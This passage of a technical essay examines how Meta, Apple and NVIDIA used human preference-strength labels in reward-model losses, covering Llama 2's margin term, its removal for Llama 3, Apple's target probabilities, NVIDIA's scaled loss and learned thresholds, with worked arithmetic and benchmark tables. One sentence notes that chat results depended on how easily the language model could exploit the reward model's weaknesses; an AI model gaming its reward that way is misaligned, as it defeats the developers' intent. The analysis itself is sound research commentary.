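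Meta trained the final helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, mixed with data sampled from its safety comparisons and the open-source datasets. Touvron and colleagues don't explain what margin they used for pairs without a rating. Zero is the obvious choice, but a margin increases a pair's influence on the score gap, so Meta's strongly rated pairs would then have more influence than both the open-source pairs and its own weakly rated ones.

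The gains could also come from giving more weight to Meta's data. The test pairs came from Meta's annotators, so a reward model trained with more weight on Meta's data may well score higher on them, even if the strength labels add nothing. A run with the same margin for every Meta pair would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Meta reports no such run. It is also unclear whether the models in the ablation were trained on the same data mixture as the final one.

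### The top level and its shrinking share

Meta had a reason to accept a small gain at the top level even if the average barely changed. Touvron and colleagues stress that accuracy on more distinct responses matters most for improving Llama 2-Chat, and note that annotators also agree more on such pairs. They present no experiment for the first claim, but rejection sampling illustrates the logic. Suppose the reward model chooses among twenty answers to the basil question. If it misranks two nearly identical answers, the chat model trains on one that is almost as good, but if it prefers the answer that only advises a sunny window to the one that covers light, watering and pruning, the chat model trains on a clearly worse answer.

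However, such pairs became rarer over time. Meta found that the share of "negligibly better/unsure" ratings rose sharply over successive batches, while the share of stronger ratings such as "significantly better" fell. As the chat models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers.

The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta brought in more annotators and they became faster. Most of the training data therefore comes from the later weeks, when strong ratings were less common. But Meta held out the same number of test examples from every batch, so if all 14 batches are in the test set, the first seven supply half of its pairs while containing only 20% of all the comparisons. Strong labels would then be more common in the test set than in the data as a whole, and much more common than in the latest batch.

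This matters particularly for the large margin, whose benefit depends on the mix of labels. If Meta's figures for each level are taken at face value, the large margin's average gain would be 0.7 points on a test set divided equally among the four levels. If 5% of the pairs were "significantly better", 15% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 50% at the weakest level, the gain would be 0.3 points. The small margin's gain would fall only from 0.7 to 0.6, because it also improved accuracy at the weakest level. These mixes are hypothetical because Meta shows the drift in a chart without giving the underlying shares.

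The top level still matters despite the drift, because even a good chat model sometimes produces a bad answer, and the reward model has to recognise it. But each new batch contains a smaller proportion of the pairs on which the margin helps most, so the margin's effect on average accuracy could fade even if it worked exactly as before.

### Scores at two extremes

Besides measuring accuracy, Touvron and colleagues plotted the distribution of the reward model's scores over the test set. With the margin, the scores separated into two groups, one at each extreme, and they separated more strongly with the larger margin. They warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution, and suggested future work on calibrating the scores.

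The margin may have divided the responses into two groups, or it may only have spread the scores out. Meta's reward models pass their raw scores through the logistic function, which converts them to values between 0 and 1. A raw score of 1 becomes 0.73, 3 becomes 0.95 and 5 becomes 0.99. If Meta plotted the converted scores, widely spread raw scores would cluster near 0 and 1. A bell-shaped distribution of raw scores centred on zero has two peaks after conversion if its standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.4. A margin that only spread out the raw scores could therefore also produce a plot with two peaks.

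The two possibilities have different consequences for PPO, because Meta transformed the scores before using them as rewards. For each response, it first took the safety model's score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. It then applied the logit function, which reverses the logistic function, to recover the raw score. Finally, it "whitened" the raw scores. Huang and colleagues describe whitening as subtracting the mean from a set of values and dividing by their standard deviation, with an option to add the mean back.

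If the margin only stretched the raw scores, whitening cancels the change, because tripling every score also triples the standard deviation that whitening divides by. But whitening preserves a real separation of the scores into two groups. For example, if six responses have raw scores of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the best response is 0.59 ahead of the second best after whitening. If the raw scores are instead −3.2, −3.0, −2.8, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, that lead is only 0.07, while the lowest score in the upper group is 1.86 above the highest in the lower group.

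In the second case, PPO gets a large reward for moving the language model from bad answers to good ones and very little for making a good answer better. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can easily outweigh a gain of 0.07. This would work against the margin term's purpose, which is to make scores reflect how much better one response is than another. Rejection sampling, Meta's only method until the fourth version of the chat model, would be unaffected.

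Stretching the scores can still matter before the whitening step, because the safety cut-off of 0.15 applies to scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A raw safety score of −1 becomes 0.27, which is above the cut-off, but doubling it to −2 gives 0.12, which is below. Meta chose the cut-off by checking how well it identified unsafe responses in the safety test set, so it could have adjusted for the stretching. It is unclear whether the safety reward model used a margin at all, since Meta reports the ablation only for helpfulness.

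Meta ran one test of whether its reward models' scores reflect quality as well as rank. Three annotators rated individual answers on a seven-point scale, and Touvron and colleagues found the reward models well calibrated overall with these ratings. This is encouraging for the margin's stated aim, but they report no comparison with a reward model trained without the margin. Average scores could also rise steadily with the ratings even if individual scores cluster at two extremes.

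### The missing comparison of chat models

Meta reports no comparison between chat models trained with and without the margin in the reward model. Its argument that a more accurate reward model makes a better chat model holds only if everything else is equal, and the margin also changes the distribution of the reward scores.

Later experiments suggest that small gains in a reward model's accuracy may not improve the language model trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, also tested different reward models in PPO. The weakest gave worse results, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Meta largely avoided both problems by starting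 its reward models from chat models and collecting new comparisons for each round. If the same pattern held for Llama 2, half a point of accuracy would have made little difference to the chat model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied one RLHF recipe with reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. But a higher score on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, did not necessarily lead to a higher ArenaHard score. ArenaHard results depended more on how easily the language model could exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

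Neither experiment tested a margin. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) is a closer template for the missing comparison. It measured the accuracy of several reward models and the variance of their scores, then trained a language model with each one. Doing the same with Meta's three reward models would show whether the extra accuracy on clearly different responses was worth the change in the scores.

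## Llama 3: the margin removed, the labels kept

Meta dropped the margin a year later without publishing a second ablation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the reward model's training objective as otherwise unchanged from Llama 2 and attributes the removal to "diminishing improvements after data scaling".

### The stated reason

That phrase does not specify what improved, by how much, or over what range of data. The improvements may be in pairwise accuracy, as in the Llama 2 ablation, or in the chat model. Meta gives no table of results with and without the margin and no accuracy for each strength label, so readers cannot check whether the gain on "significantly better" pairs, the largest in Llama 2, shrank along with the average.

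The Llama 3 paper also omits the number of comparisons, which Meta published for every weekly batch of Llama 2 data. It gives only percentages: 82% of comparisons are general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% multilingual. Responses averaged 284 tokens (word pieces), up from 234, which Meta takes as a sign of more complex tasks. These figures don't show whether "data scaling" means twice as many comparisons or ten times as many.

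Meta also changed the format of the reward model's training data. It put all the responses to a prompt in a single row, in random order, where the standard method gives each response its own row. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this made training more efficient without reducing accuracy in ablations, but again gives no figures.

The margin may also still have helped a little, since "diminishing" doesn't mean zero, and Meta may have decided that a small gain didn't justify a term whose values someone has to choose by hand. That would fit the Llama Team's emphasis on managing complexity, which it lists among its three main levers for developing good models, citing its relatively simple post-training procedure as an example.

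Chance could also have contributed. The average gain in Llama 2 was about half a point, no bigger than the likely variation between training runs. If luck inflated that first measurement, a repeat would tend to show a smaller gain even if the extra data made no difference. A true gain of 0.25 points would also have been hard to distinguish from no gain in the repeat.

### From the loss to a filter

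Annotators still rated every preference on four levels, but Meta now used the ratings to select pairs before training. It trained the reward model and ran DPO only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Meta would have kept the basil pair, which was rated "better", but would have excluded it from both if the annotator had picked "slightly better".

The filter uses less of the label's information than the margin did, because it reduces four levels to two groups, but it gives the label much more influence. The table compares the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap when a pair's two scores are equal, scaled so that a "significantly better" pair is 1.

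| Strength label | Small margin | Large margin | Llama 3's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Slightly better | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Lowest level | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0 |

Under the margin loss, a minority with strong preferences could outweigh a majority with weak ones only if it held at least a third of the votes. The filter has no such minimum. If 5% of annotators find response A significantly better and 95% find response B slightly better, the filter keeps only the votes for A, and the reward model trains on what looks like unanimous support for A. This does no harm if the weak votes are mostly noise, but if they reflect a real preference, the filter removes that preference from the training data.

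Meta doesn't say how many pairs the filter discarded, but Llama 2's results allow a rough estimate of how many it would have removed from that model's data. The no-margin model's average accuracy of 62.5% lies between its accuracies on strongly and weakly rated pairs. If the average covers all test pairs equally, the top two levels must have made up between 14% and 65% of them, and the filter would have removed the other 35% to 86%. The dataset could therefore have grown much more between the two models than the number of pairs used for training.

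Later batches would probably have lost more because strong ratings became rarer as Llama 2-Chat improved. For Llama 3, Meta made prompts more complex after each round to target the model's weak areas. Harder prompts may have kept the two responses further apart in quality, but Meta doesn't report a distribution of ratings that would show this.

It is also unclear where the filter came from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes using all the preference data after removing similar responses as "following Llama 2", but Touvron and colleagues describe no such filter. They trained the helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's helpfulness data and gave the weakest preference level a margin of zero, which would serve no purpose if those pairs had been removed. The only pairs they describe excluding are safety pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one.

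The simplest reading is that "following Llama 2" refers to using all the data and that the filter was new. But Meta may have filtered Llama 2's data too, without reporting it. If so, the filter was already in place when the margin improved accuracy, and it can't explain why the margin later stopped helping.

### More data, and probably a larger model

Meta attributes the margin's removal to the growth in data. The filter, the move from PPO to DPO, and the introduction of edited responses could also have made the margin less useful, though Meta doesn't connect any of them to the removal.

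Meta's explanation is consistent with the earlier argument that, with unlimited votes, the Bradley–Terry loss already ranks responses correctly. A small calculation shows how the margin's benefit could fade as the number of votes grows. Suppose a reward model sees several comparisons of a thorough response with a brief one and treats them all alike. In each comparison, the annotator is equally likely to rate the thorough response "significantly better" or to see no difference, toss a coin and mark the choice "unsure". The reward model should score the thorough response higher, and the table gives the chance that it doesn't.

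| Similar comparisons | Bradley–Terry loss | Large margin | Reduction in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 6.4% | 3.9 |
| 11 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| 25 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3 |

With one comparison, the margin can't help, because a single vote decides the ranking with or without it. With five comparisons, the margin prevents over a third of the errors. By 25, the coin-toss votes have mostly cancelled out, so there are almost no errors left to prevent.

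Llama 2's data had not reached that point overall. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of data and found that accuracy was still rising when they had used all of it. More comparisons could therefore still have provided some of the margin's benefit. They don't report results for the same series with and without the margin, which would have tested this directly.

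The reward model probably grew too. Unless otherwise noted, Meta's description of post-training applies to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, while the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters. A larger reward model can distinguish more kinds of comparison, so it less often has to give the same score gap to pairs that need different ones. That would also reduce the margin's effect on the ranking, but readers couldn't tell this from Meta's phrase about data.

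However, Meta was also adding harder prompts and covering programming, tool use and several languages, so more data didn't necessarily mean more comparisons of each kind. The reward model may have had plenty of comparisons for ordinary English questions but few for a new area, where strength labels could still have helped. Results for each area would show whether they did.

### Two levels instead of four

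The filter may already have achieved most of the margin's effect, an inference that the arithmetic supports. Once Meta discarded the two lower levels, the remaining pairs would have had margins of 3 and 2 under the large setting, or 1 and 2/3 under the small one. When the scores are equal, a "significantly better" vote counts only 1.08 times as much as a "better" vote under the large setting, and 1.11 times under the small one. Before filtering, the strongest vote counted 1.91 times as much as the weakest under the large setting, and 1.46 times under the small one.

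A margin could therefore change the ranking only when the votes were nearly tied, and would otherwise only widen the gaps between scores. Under the large setting, a minority would need about 48% of the votes to win.

In the example with five similar comparisons, filtering alone cuts the chance of a wrong ranking to 1.6%, compared with 6.4% for the large margin. The ranking can be wrong only if all five comparisons are coin tosses, because the filter then removes them all and the reward model's ranking is random. Adding a margin after filtering changes nothing, because the remaining comparisons all agree.

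Meta doesn't say whether it introduced the filter before or after it saw the margin's improvements diminish. If the filter came later, it may have replaced the margin, but it can't have caused the improvements to diminish.

The large margin's measured gain also depends on the test set. If Meta had filtered its test pairs the same way as its training pairs, the gain should at first have looked larger than in the Llama 2 ablation, at about 1.1 points instead of 0.4 for equal numbers of pairs at the two levels. A decline measured on such a test set would therefore need a strong cause.

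### Ranking without PPO

For Llama 3, Meta chose DPO over PPO, which also changed how it used the reward model. DPO doesn't use the model's scores, and rejection sampling uses only their order within a prompt, so Meta had less reason to care about the size of the score gaps. It also no longer had to worry about PPO's sensitivity to the two-group pattern that the margin had produced in Llama 2's scores.

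This is also an inference, and there are two objections to it. Llama 2-Chat used only rejection sampling until its fourth version, so Meta had thought the margin worth testing even when PPO played little part in training. Meta also used the size of the reward scores to select fine-tuning data for Llama 3.

For that selection, Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter, which means comparing responses to different prompts. It also asked a Llama 3 model to rate examples, for instance on accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two methods often disagreed, but combining them found the most good examples on an internal test, so Meta kept whatever either method marked as high quality.

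The Bradley–Terry loss and the margin loss both depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so neither sets a common scale for comparing responses to different prompts. In practice, a reward model may learn a fairly consistent scale because similar features recur across prompts. Touvron and colleagues found that their reward scores matched human quality ratings closely enough for the scores to be used to judge single responses.

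A margin can still change which responses reach the top quarter. As shown earlier, it can give a wider score gap to a pair with a strong preference rating and 70% support than to a pair with a weak rating and 90% support. If each pair's scores are centred on zero, the better response in the first pair ranks above the better response in the second. This would improve the selection if Meta wanted responses that clearly beat an alternative, but not if it wanted responses that people consistently choose.

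Meta's switch away from PPO is therefore a better explanation for why it could drop the margin than for why the margin's benefit shrank. If the margin's improvements were in pairwise accuracy, they wouldn't depend on which algorithm Meta used afterwards.

### Edited responses without a rating

When Llama 3's annotators edited the chosen response, the edited, chosen and rejected responses formed three ranked pairs, but the strength label described only one of them.

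A margin term would also need values for the two pairs that include the edited response. The edited response presumably beats the rejected one by at least as much as the chosen response does, so Meta could have used the label for the chosen and rejected responses as a minimum. There is no comparable label for the edited and chosen responses. The edit might correct one word in the basil answer or add a missing section on watering. A margin of zero would treat both edits as negligible, and any larger value would be a guess.

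Dropping the margin avoids the problem, but that is unlikely to be the main reason Meta dropped it. Llama 2's training data already included open-source comparisons without Meta's ratings, and Meta used the margin anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says only that "a portion" of the data included edits, and doesn't connect the edits to the change in the loss.

Edits may have affected the margin's value in another way. The filter removes pairs of similar responses because annotators' choices between them are unreliable. An edited response can be very similar to the original, but its place in the ranking is fairly reliable because the annotator changed it to improve it. Edits could therefore teach the reward model about small differences without the near-random choices found at the weakest level. It is unclear how the filter treated an edited response when the original pair had a weak rating.

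### An experiment to separate the explanations

Meta could distinguish these explanations by training reward models with and without the margin while changing one other thing at a time. It would need several amounts of data, filtered and unfiltered versions, and versions without edited responses. Filtering also makes a dataset smaller, so each filtered version would need an unfiltered one with the same number of pairs for comparison. The explanations predict different results:

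| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More data | The margin's gain shrinks as the unfiltered dataset grows |
| The filter | The gain is smaller on filtered data than on the same number of unfiltered pairs |
| The move to DPO | The gain in pairwise accuracy remains, but only chat models trained with PPO benefit from the wider score gaps |
| Edited responses | The gain returns when Meta leaves the edited responses out |

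More than one of these could be true. For example, the data and the filter could both have reduced the gain, and measuring how much each contributed would require varying them separately.

The comparison would also need large test sets and repeated training runs. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, a difference of 0.25 points reaches twice its standard error only with about 64,000 test pairs. Meta also averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings, including reward models, so the comparison should use the individual models before averaging. It would need to measure accuracy at all four levels, since a reward model trained only on separable pairs might do worse on close ones.

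### Graded labels in other reward models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes experiments with images, in which Meta used a seven-point scale to rate preference pairs. The vision reward model had the same training objective as the language one, so it had no margin. Meta added a penalty on the square of the scores to stop them from drifting. The penalty also discourages very wide score gaps, roughly the opposite of a margin's effect. Meta made some of the pairs by having a language model insert errors into good answers, so the better answer was known but no human had rated the strength of the preference. Meta doesn't say what it did with the seven levels, though it refers back to the language model's procedure for producing clearly ranked pairs, which includes the filter. This comparison doesn't cover Meta's reports on later models such as Llama 4, so the margin may have returned.

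Like Llama 2's reward model, UltraRM includes preference levels in its loss as a margin, according to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024).

Apple chose a different loss for the same kind of label. In July 2024, six days after Meta's Llama 3 report, Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, described a reward model trained on four levels almost identical to Llama 2's. Each level sets a target probability p, and the loss for a pair is

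−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

This is the average Bradley–Terry loss over a group of annotators when a share p of them chose the preferred response. A single "significantly better" rating counts as if 95 out of 100 annotators had chosen that response. The targets below are Apple's, and the other columns follow from the formula. The pull is p − σ(Δ), and when it is negative, training narrows the gap between the two scores.

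| Strength label | Target p | Gap with the lowest loss | Pull at gap 0 | Pull at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Both losses lead to wider score gaps for stronger labels. But for a "better" pair, Apple's loss pushes the scores back together once the gap passes 1.73, whereas the margin loss would keep pushing them apart. This makes extreme scores like those Meta saw with the margin less likely.

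Apple's loss also gives the label more influence over the ranking. When the scores are equal, a vote at the strongest level counts three times as much as one at the weakest, compared with 1.91 times under Meta's large margin. A minority with strong preferences can therefore win with just over 25% of the votes, whereas it needs 34% under Meta's large margin.

Meta's margin treats the label as a distance between responses, while Apple's target treats it as a level of agreement among annotators. Apple's interpretation fits Bradley–Terry better, but it fails when nearly all annotators would agree on a slight preference. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, the label "negligibly better" sets the target at 65% agreement, when the true figure would be close to 100%.

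Gunter and colleagues state that their loss worked better than the margin loss. They give no figures and don't say which margin values they tried or how much data they used. They also report no comparison with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so their claim doesn't show how much the strength labels themselves contributed.

Apple also trained its reward model on annotators' separate grades of each response for instruction following, truthfulness, harmlessness and length, each on three levels. Extra outputs of the reward model predicted these grades, and Apple added the prediction errors to the loss. Gunter and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, again without giving figures.

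Apple also had more use for the size of the score gaps than Meta did with Llama 3. Besides rejection sampling and DPO, it used a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. A response that beats this average by a wide gap has more effect on training than one that beats it narrowly. This fits the idea that strength labels in the loss matter more when a later stage uses the size of the score gaps. However, two companies are very little evidence, and Apple says it preferred its loss to the margin because it performed better.

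Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* lists human preference labels and "lots of filtering" among the practices Apple, Meta and Nvidia share. The phrase refers to filtering in general. Gunter and colleagues set a target even for "negligibly better" pairs, which suggests they kept at least some of those pairs in training.

A year later, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) described Apple's reward model as combining a preference loss with grades for single responses, "similar to" the previous version, but did not mention preference levels or target probabilities. Apple may have kept the earlier loss without describing it again.

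By then Apple was also using human ratings to select training prompts. It trained a separate reward model to predict whether annotators' preferences between two responses would agree with their ratings of each response's helpfulness. Among prompts with similar meanings, it kept those with the highest predicted agreement and used them for reinforcement learning. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports gains over an earlier set of prompts of 4% on Arena Hard, a test of chat ability, and 1.3–2.0% in overall satisfaction in human evaluations. Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two sets.

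## Experiments outside Meta

Meta and Apple tested their losses on their own annotations, which other researchers can't use. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) published a dataset with human labels for preference strength and compared three losses on it. This is the most direct test of Llama 2's margin outside Meta, and the result fits poorly with the idea that the margin helps most when data is scarce.

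### Three losses on one dataset

For each prompt, three to five annotators compared two responses and rated one of them "slightly better", "better" or "much better", coded as 1, 2 and 3. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, "much better" covered cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one, while "slightly better" required two answers that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well.

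For each comparison, NVIDIA then kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of comparisons in which even those three ratings were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 training pairs. Meta had collected about 200 times as many comparisons for Llama 2.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with three losses: the Bradley–Terry loss, the margin loss with the preference strength m as the margin, and their own scaled loss, −m log σ(Δ), which multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by m. Scaling has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the data three times. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained for one pass over the data, or about 53 updates of 128 pairs each. They then repeated the comparison starting from a regression model that had already learned to predict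 the helpfulness grades, from 0 to 4, that annotators gave to single responses.

The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. Its Chat-Hard category compares great answers with good ones, Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning compares correct and incorrect mathematics and code. The overall score is the average accuracy across all four categories.

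| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Base model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Base model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
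| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

When training started from the base model, adding the margin to the Bradley–Terry loss did not change the overall score, although it raised Safety by 4.1 points and lowered Reasoning by 3.1. When training started from the regression model, the margin loss scored 0.3 points higher than plain Bradley–Terry. However, the regression model had already scored 93.0 before this training. The margin loss only matched that score, and the scaled loss was the only one of the three to improve on it.

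These are single runs, and Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint (a saved stage of training) to report by its RewardBench score, so every figure is the best of several. If two models disagree on 5% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.4 points, and probably more because the four categories count equally whatever their size. When Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's and retrained the best of the six models, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The margin's 0.3-point lead is therefore too small to mean anything. The scaled loss's lead over Bradley–Terry, 1.2 points from one starting point and 1.0 from the other, is more believable.

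Much of that lead came from Chat-Hard, where the scaled loss gained about three points from both starting points. This is a little surprising, because Chat-Hard is supposed to test small differences and the loss gives less weight to pairs that have them. The annotation guidelines may explain the gain. Part of Chat-Hard comes from a test of whether a judge notices that a response hasn't followed its instructions. NVIDIA told its annotators to reserve "slightly better" for pairs without that kind of fault, so giving more weight to the stronger labels also gives more weight to instruction following.

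### Why weighting did better than shifting

Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the losses on example pairs. Suppose annotators rated one response "much better" than another, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.313, the scaled loss is 0.940 and the margin loss is 2.127. If the model scores the better response 3 points lower, the losses are 3.049, 9.146 and 6.002. So the scaled loss is higher than the margin loss for the serious mistake and lower for the correct ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest that a high loss on correct rankings could lead the model to move away from those rankings.

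For the pair itself, that can't happen, since a wider gap always lowers the margin loss. The damage, if there is any, is to other pairs, which have to share the same parameters. The slope of the loss shows how strongly each pair competes for them:

| Score gap Δ | Pull, Bradley–Terry | Pull, margin of 3 | Pull, scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
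| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With the margin, a "much better" pair that the model ranks badly wrong produces a gradient only twice as large as one it already ranks correctly with a reward gap of 3. With either of the other losses, the gradient is 20 times as large. Wang and colleagues list eight example cases, four of them ranked correctly. The four wrongly ranked cases contribute 66% of the total gradient under the margin loss and 84% under the other two.

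This might explain why the scaled loss beat the margin loss, but not why it beat Bradley–Terry, since the scaled loss and Bradley–Terry concentrate on mistakes equally. They differ only in how much weight each label gets. Under the scaled loss, a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" pair with the same score gap. NVIDIA's margin loss also favours the stronger label, but only slightly. Its lowest level has a margin of 1, where Meta's had 0, so when the scores are equal, the strongest label counts only 1.30 times as much as the weakest. If a minority of annotators strongly preferred one response and the rest slightly preferred the other, the minority would need 43% of the votes to win, compared with just over 25% under the scaled loss.

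Wang and colleagues also argue that the weights should help because annotators make more mistakes when the difference between responses is slight, so giving those pairs less weight reduces the effect of those mistakes. The same argument favoured Meta's margin, but the weighted loss applies it more strongly. An easy test would be to shuffle the strengths among the pairs while leaving the choices unchanged, which should remove the gain if the explanation is right, but they report no such run.

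The scaled loss also changes the meaning of the scores less than a margin does. If everyone who compares two responses gives the same strength label, the weight multiplies the whole loss for that pair, so the score gap that minimizes the loss is the same as under Bradley–Terry. When 80% of annotators prefer one response, that gap is 1.39, whereas a margin of 3 raises it to 4.10. The scaled loss changes the gap only when annotators who prefer one response report a different strength of preference from those who prefer the other, or when the model has to fit several kinds of pair at once.

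### A small dataset on which the margin didn't help

The margin's benefit was not large on 6,766 pairs, though it should have been if the benefit shrinks as data grows, as Meta reported. There are several possible reasons for this discrepancy.

The data cleaning may matter most. In the earlier calculations, the margin helped because some choices were nearly random and had a weak preference label that identified them. NVIDIA averaged several people's ratings and discarded the comparisons on which they couldn't agree, which removes many of the nearly random choices before training. It also told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, so even those choices followed a rule. For a similar reason, the margin would have added little after Llama 3's filtering.

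NVIDIA's ablations measured how much cleaning the data helped. For a model initialized from the regression model and trained with the scaled loss, removing the filter for widely spread ratings lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. Removing the filter and using every annotation, instead of the three most similar, lowered it to 92.3. These drops are as large as the scaled loss's advantage over Bradley–Terry. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of loss functions on the uncleaned data, where the margin would have been most likely to help.

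The base model also matters, because the calculations about scarce data assumed a reward model that starts with no ability to tell which response is better. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had already been through Meta's post-training, and it scored 84.0 on RewardBench when simply prompted to pick the better response. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to train the model to express this ability as scores, in which case the reward model had enough information despite the small dataset.

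RewardBench also differs from Meta's test. Meta's reward models got about 63% of its held-out pairs right, and those pairs came from the same annotators as the training data. NVIDIA's models got more than 90% right on RewardBench, which takes its pairs from other sources. RewardBench has no ratings of how strongly anyone preferred the better response, so its results can't show whether the margin helped on the most separable pairs, where Meta found its largest gain. An average gain of half a point, like the one Meta measured, would also be hard to see in NVIDIA's results.

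NVIDIA's margins also differed from Meta's. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 pushed the model toward a wide score gap on every pair, including the "slightly better" pairs that make up about 43% of the data, while barely changing the balance between labels. Meta's settings of 0 to 3 and 0 to 1 might have done better. NVIDIA's experiment is therefore evidence against one version of the margin on clean data. It used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether Meta was right about the effect of more data.

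### The same comparison in DPO

Wang and colleagues also built three versions of DPO by replacing the score gap with DPO's term for the change in log-probabilities. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each version and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks that use a GPT-4 model as the judge. In MT Bench, the judge grades answers from 1 to 10, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard measure how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model.

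| DPO version | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (standard error) | Arena Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.7) | 52.8 (50.1–55.5) |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 (1.7) | 52.6 (49.9–55.4) |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.7) | 52.9 (50.5–56.0) |

The figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the scaled version is the best, which they take as a sign that modelling preference strength matters. The differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are well within the error ranges. MT Bench has only 160 prompts, is reported without an error range, and was also used to help choose which checkpoint to keep. On Arena Hard, all three versions scored lower than the model they started from, which scored 55.7.

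The margin should have little effect in this setting because DPO multiplies the change in log-probabilities by β, and the best margin run used a β of 0.001. For DPO's version of the score gap to reach 1, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow to e^1000 times its value under the reference model. Training comes nowhere near that, so each pair's weight in the gradient stays close to its starting value of σ(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 depending on the label. The margin therefore mildly reweights the pairs but no longer affects the size of the gap, which was its original purpose.

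NVIDIA then trained chat models with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and both did better than any version of DPO. For the main runs, it used its best reward model, trained with the scaled loss. It also tried PPO with an earlier regression model, but it reports no run with a reward model trained on the margin loss. Neither NVIDIA nor the Llama 2 report compares chat models trained with and without a margin in the reward model's loss.

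### Learning the thresholds from data

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3, kept strength labels from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response is better. The dataset alone doesn't show how NVIDIA's later reward models use these labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on both datasets to test a different way of using the labels.

Their objection applies equally to Meta's margins, NVIDIA's weights and Apple's target probabilities. In each case somebody has to pick the numbers, and no model of how people choose between "slightly better" and "better" determines what they should be. A developer who moves from four levels to seven has to pick them again.

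Afsharrad and colleagues instead use an ordered logit, the model with cutpoints along a single scale, and learn the cutpoints, which they call thresholds, during training. The basil pair has a gap of 1. If the learned thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with their mirror images below zero, the label "better" covers the range from 1.5 to 3, and its probability is σ(3 − 1) − σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.26. The probability is 0.24 for "slightly better", 0.20 for a tie, 0.12 for "much better", and 0.18 in total for the three labels that favour the other response. If the annotator picked "better", the loss is −log 0.26, or 1.35.

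Training can set each of these to a sensible value, as it can with Rao and Kupper's threshold, because raising one makes a label more likely only by making the neighbouring label less likely.

The method still leaves an arbitrary number to choose. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model puts every training pair between the right thresholds, it can always lower the loss further by multiplying all its scores and thresholds by the same factor. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds, and they had to tune its strength for each model and dataset. Choosing one number that sets the overall scale is still better than choosing a separate number for each label.

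They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two datasets and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. The table averages the results over the six combinations of model and dataset.

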